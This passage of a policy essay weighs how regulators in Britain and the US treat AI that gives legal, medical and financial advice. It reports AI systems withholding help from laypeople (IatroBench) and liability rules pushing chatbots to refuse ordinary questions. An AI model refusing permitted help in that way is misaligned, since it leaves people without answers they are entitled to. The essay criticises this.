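Disclaimers can also put people off good advice. In the invented service with 50 new users and 3 switchers, the total gain was £1,820. If a disclaimer drove away a tenth of both groups, the gain would fall by £182. To offset this, the disclaimer would have to raise the average value of the advice to the remaining users from £40 to about £44, perhaps by getting a few of them to check before they withdrew a pension. That seems achievable, and it would be easier if the disclaimer also told them where to check, because the tenant can book a free Pension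 Wise session but may not know the service exists.

### Authorising a law firm that runs on AI

A company that builds a product to give advice has a harder time arguing that it does not provide advice. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, the first law firm in England and Wales to deliver its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. A polite reminder letter costs £2, and documents such as a claim form cost about £50.

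The SRA wanted to know how the firm would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system needs the client's approval before each step. It does not propose case law, where language models' errors have most often embarrassed lawyers. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the firm produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Philip Young, the solicitor who co-founded the firm, planned to check every document at first and only samples later.

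Most of Garfield's clients would probably not have hired a solicitor otherwise, because hardly anyone pays one several hundred pounds to chase a £400 invoice. The SRA lowered the risk mainly by accepting a service that does one job and tightly limits what the system can do. Consumers and very small businesses can also complain about the firm to the Legal Ombudsman, a form of redress that ChatGPT's users lack.

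Garfield needed authorisation because conducting litigation is a reserved activity. Anyone can sell AI legal advice in England without a licence if the service does no reserved work. The SRA's safeguards therefore protect clients of the firms that seek its authorisation, and a company that only tells tenants their rights has little reason to apply.

The tenant's claim about damp falls outside Garfield's service. She is more likely to encounter the service as a debtor, if someone she owes money to uses it to sue her. Cheaper claims help a plumber whose customer won't pay, but they also bring more people to court as defendants, many without a lawyer. The welfare formula includes only the people who take the advice, so it would leave out any harm to these defendants.

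### Authorising health software

In Great Britain, makers of Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, assess their products themselves and register them with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). For higher classes, an independent organisation must check the evidence. Many symptom checkers have counted as Class I, but the MHRA plans to move more software into the higher classes. Since June 2025, makers have faced stricter duties to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents. These duties don't apply to a general-purpose chatbot that falls outside the device rules.

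In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules if it supports a doctor's decision and the doctor can review the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026, but software that advises patients does not qualify. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules on some low-risk products for the public, including symptom checklists that list possible conditions and tell people when to see a doctor. An AI system that discussed the tenant's cough and then diagnosed it would be hard to fit into that category.

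In both countries, general-purpose AI can fall outside the rules if its maker does not claim a medical purpose. The MHRA took that view of language models in 2023. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it outside the rules, but people with symptoms such as a five-week cough will still use it to find out what is wrong.

Medical device rules don't always reduce the number of people a tool reaches. Limbic Access, a chatbot that helps people in England refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapies, is certified as a Class IIa device. In 2024 Habicht and colleagues compared therapy services that adopted it with similar services that did not, using data on about 129,000 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others, with larger increases among ethnic minorities. Some of the researchers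 worked for Limbic, and the study was not randomized. Still, the tool seems to have brought in people who would not otherwise have asked for help, and it passed them to a human therapist.

Woebot closed its therapy app in June 2025, after about 1.5 million people had used it. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation, and said the agency had not worked out how to deal with language models. When an FDA advisory committee discussed AI for mental health that November, the agency had not authorised any generative AI product for that use.

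Woebot's staff wrote its replies in advance, so it was unlikely to tell a user something dangerous. Its former users can use ChatGPT for free, and ChatGPT needs no authorisation as long as OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy. Nobody seems to have studied how many switched to it, or how many stopped using any such tool. If most of them moved to a general-purpose chatbot, strict rules on mental health products left them with less protection than before.

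### Trials under a regulator's supervision

Under the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme, firms that are ready to use AI with customers work with FCA staff and a technical company, Advai, on how to test and monitor it. The FCA chose seven companies for the first group: NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. They are testing AI for uses including financial advice, debt and complaints. A second group joined in April 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA speech on the next phase of fintech innovation* (2026).

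The FCA helps these firms follow its existing rules but does not exempt them, so customers keep their usual route to the ombudsman. The scheme is small. The FCA originally planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, according to its feedback statement on regalert.today. In October it also published examples of good and poor practice. Grice lists some of the failings Rusu described, such as tools with no clear purpose, tools that exclude vulnerable customers and tools whose makers exaggerate what they can do.

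As the FCA describes it, the scheme does not compare customers who get the AI with customers who don't. A firm can therefore learn that its system works as intended without learning whether it makes anyone better off. The FCA works with these firms before they launch, when it is easiest to ask them to give the tool to a random half of their customers first.

Utah has gone further and waived rules. In 2020 its Supreme Court opened a legal "sandbox", in which approved companies can provide legal services that the ban on unauthorised practice would normally stop. One of them, Rasa Legal, uses software and staff without law degrees to help people clear old criminal records. Companies have to report data to an office set up by the court, which looks for signs of harm.

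Utah's reports describe roughly one complaint of possible harm for every few thousand services. Many clients would not notice a mistake, and some who did would not complain. But even if only one harm in 20 led to a complaint, the true rate of harm would be about 1% or lower. That is below the 1.4% at which the invented service began to do more harm than good, although a harm in Utah's data is not necessarily a £2,500 loss. The data are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the companies relied on lawyers and few let software give the advice.

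The sandbox has since shrunk from 39 approved companies at one point to 11 in 2025, according to researchers at Stanford Law School. The drop came after the court began to require companies to show that they were reaching people whom lawyers did not serve. That requirement is right if the aim is to help new users, but it also removed companies that were producing data.

Utah's health trial gives AI more authority than any of these schemes. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed to let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Patients pay $4 to renew any of about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions. Controlled drugs, including strong painkillers, are excluded. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that the AI can act alone, passing uncertain cases to a doctor. The company carries malpractice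 insurance that covers the AI's decisions, so an injured patient has someone to claim from.

Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure is only loosely related to renewals, where the danger is that something about the patient has changed since the last prescription. The reviews of 250 renewals are more relevant, but even if doctors found no serious mistakes in them, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%.

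A quick prescription renewal, even from an imperfect AI system, greatly helps a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets. But it might also replace an appointment at which a doctor would have found a new problem. Utah planned to track safety, how promptly patients get their medicines, and whether they keep taking them. It would learn more by also asking each patient what they would have done without the service.

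### Bans on AI therapy and on posing as a professional

In August 2025, Illinois made it illegal to offer therapy by AI. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work and, if the client agrees, for tasks such as preparing notes from recorded sessions. They can't let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law the same year.

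Whether the Illinois ban applies depends on what the provider offers. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app designed for mental health support, had blocked users in Illinois, while other companies had changed how they described their products or were waiting to see what the law meant. It also reported that such laws often don't cover general-purpose chatbots, which people also use for mental health support. Someone in Chicago can therefore lose access to an app designed for depression but still describe the same symptoms to ChatGPT.

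People without a therapist lose the most, and uninsured Americans use AI for mental health advice more than insured ones do. No published figures show where Illinois users went after the ban. If they went to ChatGPT, the trial by Kuta and colleagues suggests they may have lost little in the short term, since ChatGPT did about as well as a specialist app. But they could have lost safeguards that a specialist company might provide, like the staff who read Therabot's messages.

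The Illinois ban is easier to justify when patients have no choice. If an insurer stopped paying for therapists and offered a chatbot instead, thousands of patients would have to switch from one to the other at once, and the law makes that much harder. It also stops companies from selling untested products as therapy.

Researchers could measure the ban's effect with the method Bhattacharya and colleagues used for annuities. They would survey people in neighbouring counties on either side of the Illinois border about which tools they use and how they are feeling, ideally with data from before the ban. Chicago's suburbs extend into Indiana, so researchers would have plenty of people to survey.

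Other American rules stop AI from posing as a professional. In California, since January 2026, companies may not let an AI system use titles or wording that imply it is a licensed health professional. The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed therapists, doctors, lawyers or financial advisers. Users lose almost nothing under rules like these, since a chatbot can give the same answer without claiming a medical degree.

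A New York bill would go much further, making a company liable if its chatbot gave substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice coming from a person. Telling users that they were talking to a machine would not remove that liability. A tenant facing eviction could sue over a wrong answer, a suit that would generally have little chance of success now. But the safest response for the company would be to refuse legal and medical questions, which would leave her without an answer. *IatroBench* found AI systems already withholding help from laypeople that they gave to doctors, even without such a law.

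### A public service

Mills's seventh recommendation is that the FCA explore a free AI service for questions about money. He warns that the most capable AI may be behind subscriptions or come from companies with products to sell, which could make support hardest to get for the people who need it most. Free models already did worse than paid ones in Saturn's benchmark.

The FCA would bring the partners together, and the Money and Pensions Service, the public body behind MoneyHelper and Pension Wise, might run the service. It could join up existing services, buy a system from a technology company or let the industry build one under public oversight. The service would give people information and guidance, and direct them to debt advice, pension appointments or a compensation scheme when needed. Mills proposes a feasibility study and warns that the partners' interests may not fully align.

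In the British government's first public trial of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's website, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team judged them not accurate enough for an official site. The team also found that some users played down the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A public money service would face the same problem, so it would need to be more accurate than ChatGPT to do no more harm per question.

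The bigger difficulty would be getting people to use a new public chatbot. Few savers use Pension Wise, although it is free and impartial. The chatbot would also have to persuade people to leave a system they already use for everything else. It might reach more of them if it were part of something they had already opened, such as a pension provider's website or annual statement.

A cheaper option is for the Money and Pensions Service to put its guidance into a form that AI companies can easily use, and press them to quote it when someone asks about a pension. That would help the tenant without asking her to change her habits, but the companies would decide how much of the guidance she saw. It also wouldn't help people who don't use AI. A plain web page did better than the chatbot in the FCA's trial, so any public service should have to do better than MoneyHelper's existing pages before the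 government pays for it.

Users would still have little redress. The Financial Ombudsman Service deals mainly with complaints about regulated financial firms, so someone who followed wrong guidance from the public service would probably have to complain to the body that ran it. Because the service would offer only guidance, it could explain to the tenant how funds differ but not tell her which to choose.

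### The same answer under different rules

A pension provider can build its chatbot on a model it buys from OpenAI. The FCA holds firms responsible for AI they get from suppliers, so the provider is responsible for whatever the chatbot recommends. If someone asks ChatGPT directly, the same model could recommend the same fund, but nobody would be responsible for the recommendation in that way.

| Who names a fund for the tenant | Rules on the answer | If the fund is unsuitable |
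|---|---|---|
| Her pension provider's chatbot, through targeted support | The fund must suit people in her segment, and the provider can't ignore signs that it may not suit her | She can complain to the provider, then to the ombudsman |
| A start-up's pension app without authorisation | The company may not name a fund at all | She may be able to recover money from the company, if it still has any |
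| ChatGPT | General consumer law | She has no formal route to complain, and would have to sue |

Firms object to this. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, calls for "a level playing field for regulated firms". Many of the people who wrote to Mills raised the same concern. Regulated firms have a commercial interest in this complaint because they would benefit from weaker competition, but customers are affected too. A provider worried about liability may have its chatbot refuse to name a fund and suggest an adviser instead. If the tenant then opens ChatGPT, a rule meant to protect her will have led her to use the source with the least protection.

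One response is to lighten the rules on firms. The FCA has started to do this by allowing targeted support and, from 2027, advice on a single decision. It could go further for AI by relaxing the limit on how detailed a segment can be, so that a provider's chatbot could use more of what the tenant tells it. That would improve the regulated answer and bring it closer to what ChatGPT already offers. The firm would still be accountable to the ombudsman.

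Even under lighter rules, regulated firms would carry a burden that unregulated chatbots don't. If the FCA cut its rules until firms could compete with those chatbots on cost, it would end up cutting the compensation that makes regulated advice worth seeking out. Earlier schemes for low-cost advice also failed more for lack of revenue than because of liability, which limits what deregulation could achieve. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which sells software to wealth managers, doubts that chatbots will close the advice gap under any rules unless they come with a real understanding of the client. He told International Adviser that the gap would not close "by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot".

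Others want heavier rules on general-purpose AI. The cost of meeting a standard is less of an obstacle here than for human advisers, because an AI company can spread it over millions of users. But full authorisation would require companies to check that each recommendation was suitable, and many would probably have their chatbots decline the question to avoid liability. Most people who ask ChatGPT about money have no adviser to ask instead, so they would lose whatever benefit the answer had. Some users would also switch to models they can run on their own computers, which no British regulator could supervise.

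A narrower rule that banned AI companies from taking payments from financial firms could avoid much of this. ChatGPT could still name a fund, but fund companies could not pay to be the one it named. Mills points out that AI companies may start to earn money from referrals, paid placement or sending customers to favoured products, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. The British evidence on commission is strongest on this point, because sales of products that paid high commission fell as soon as the ban took effect. The usual objection, that a ban drives small clients away, carries less weight for chatbots because each answer costs little, though a company that lost the income might offer free users a weaker model.

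The FCA has in effect chosen to wait, and there are good reasons to. The best trial of ordinary people using AI for medical questions tested models from 2024, and a rule based on those models' failings might already be out of date. Companies have not yet settled how they will charge for AI advice. A premature rule could also be hard to remove, because officials would not want to be blamed if something went wrong after they relaxed it.

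Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to gather the right kind of evidence. Mills wants the FCA to monitor how far people rely on AI, and to step in when it observes harm to consumers, distorted markets or firms avoiding the rules. Those three triggers would detect problems but miss benefits, such as a saver moving her money out of cash because a chatbot explained how, or a tenant finding out that the council could inspect her flat.

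The delay also has drawbacks. Buy Now Pay Later lenders signed up millions of customers in the six years before full regulation arrived. If regulating AI advice took as long, the tenant would be 64 by then and would already have made most of her pension decisions.
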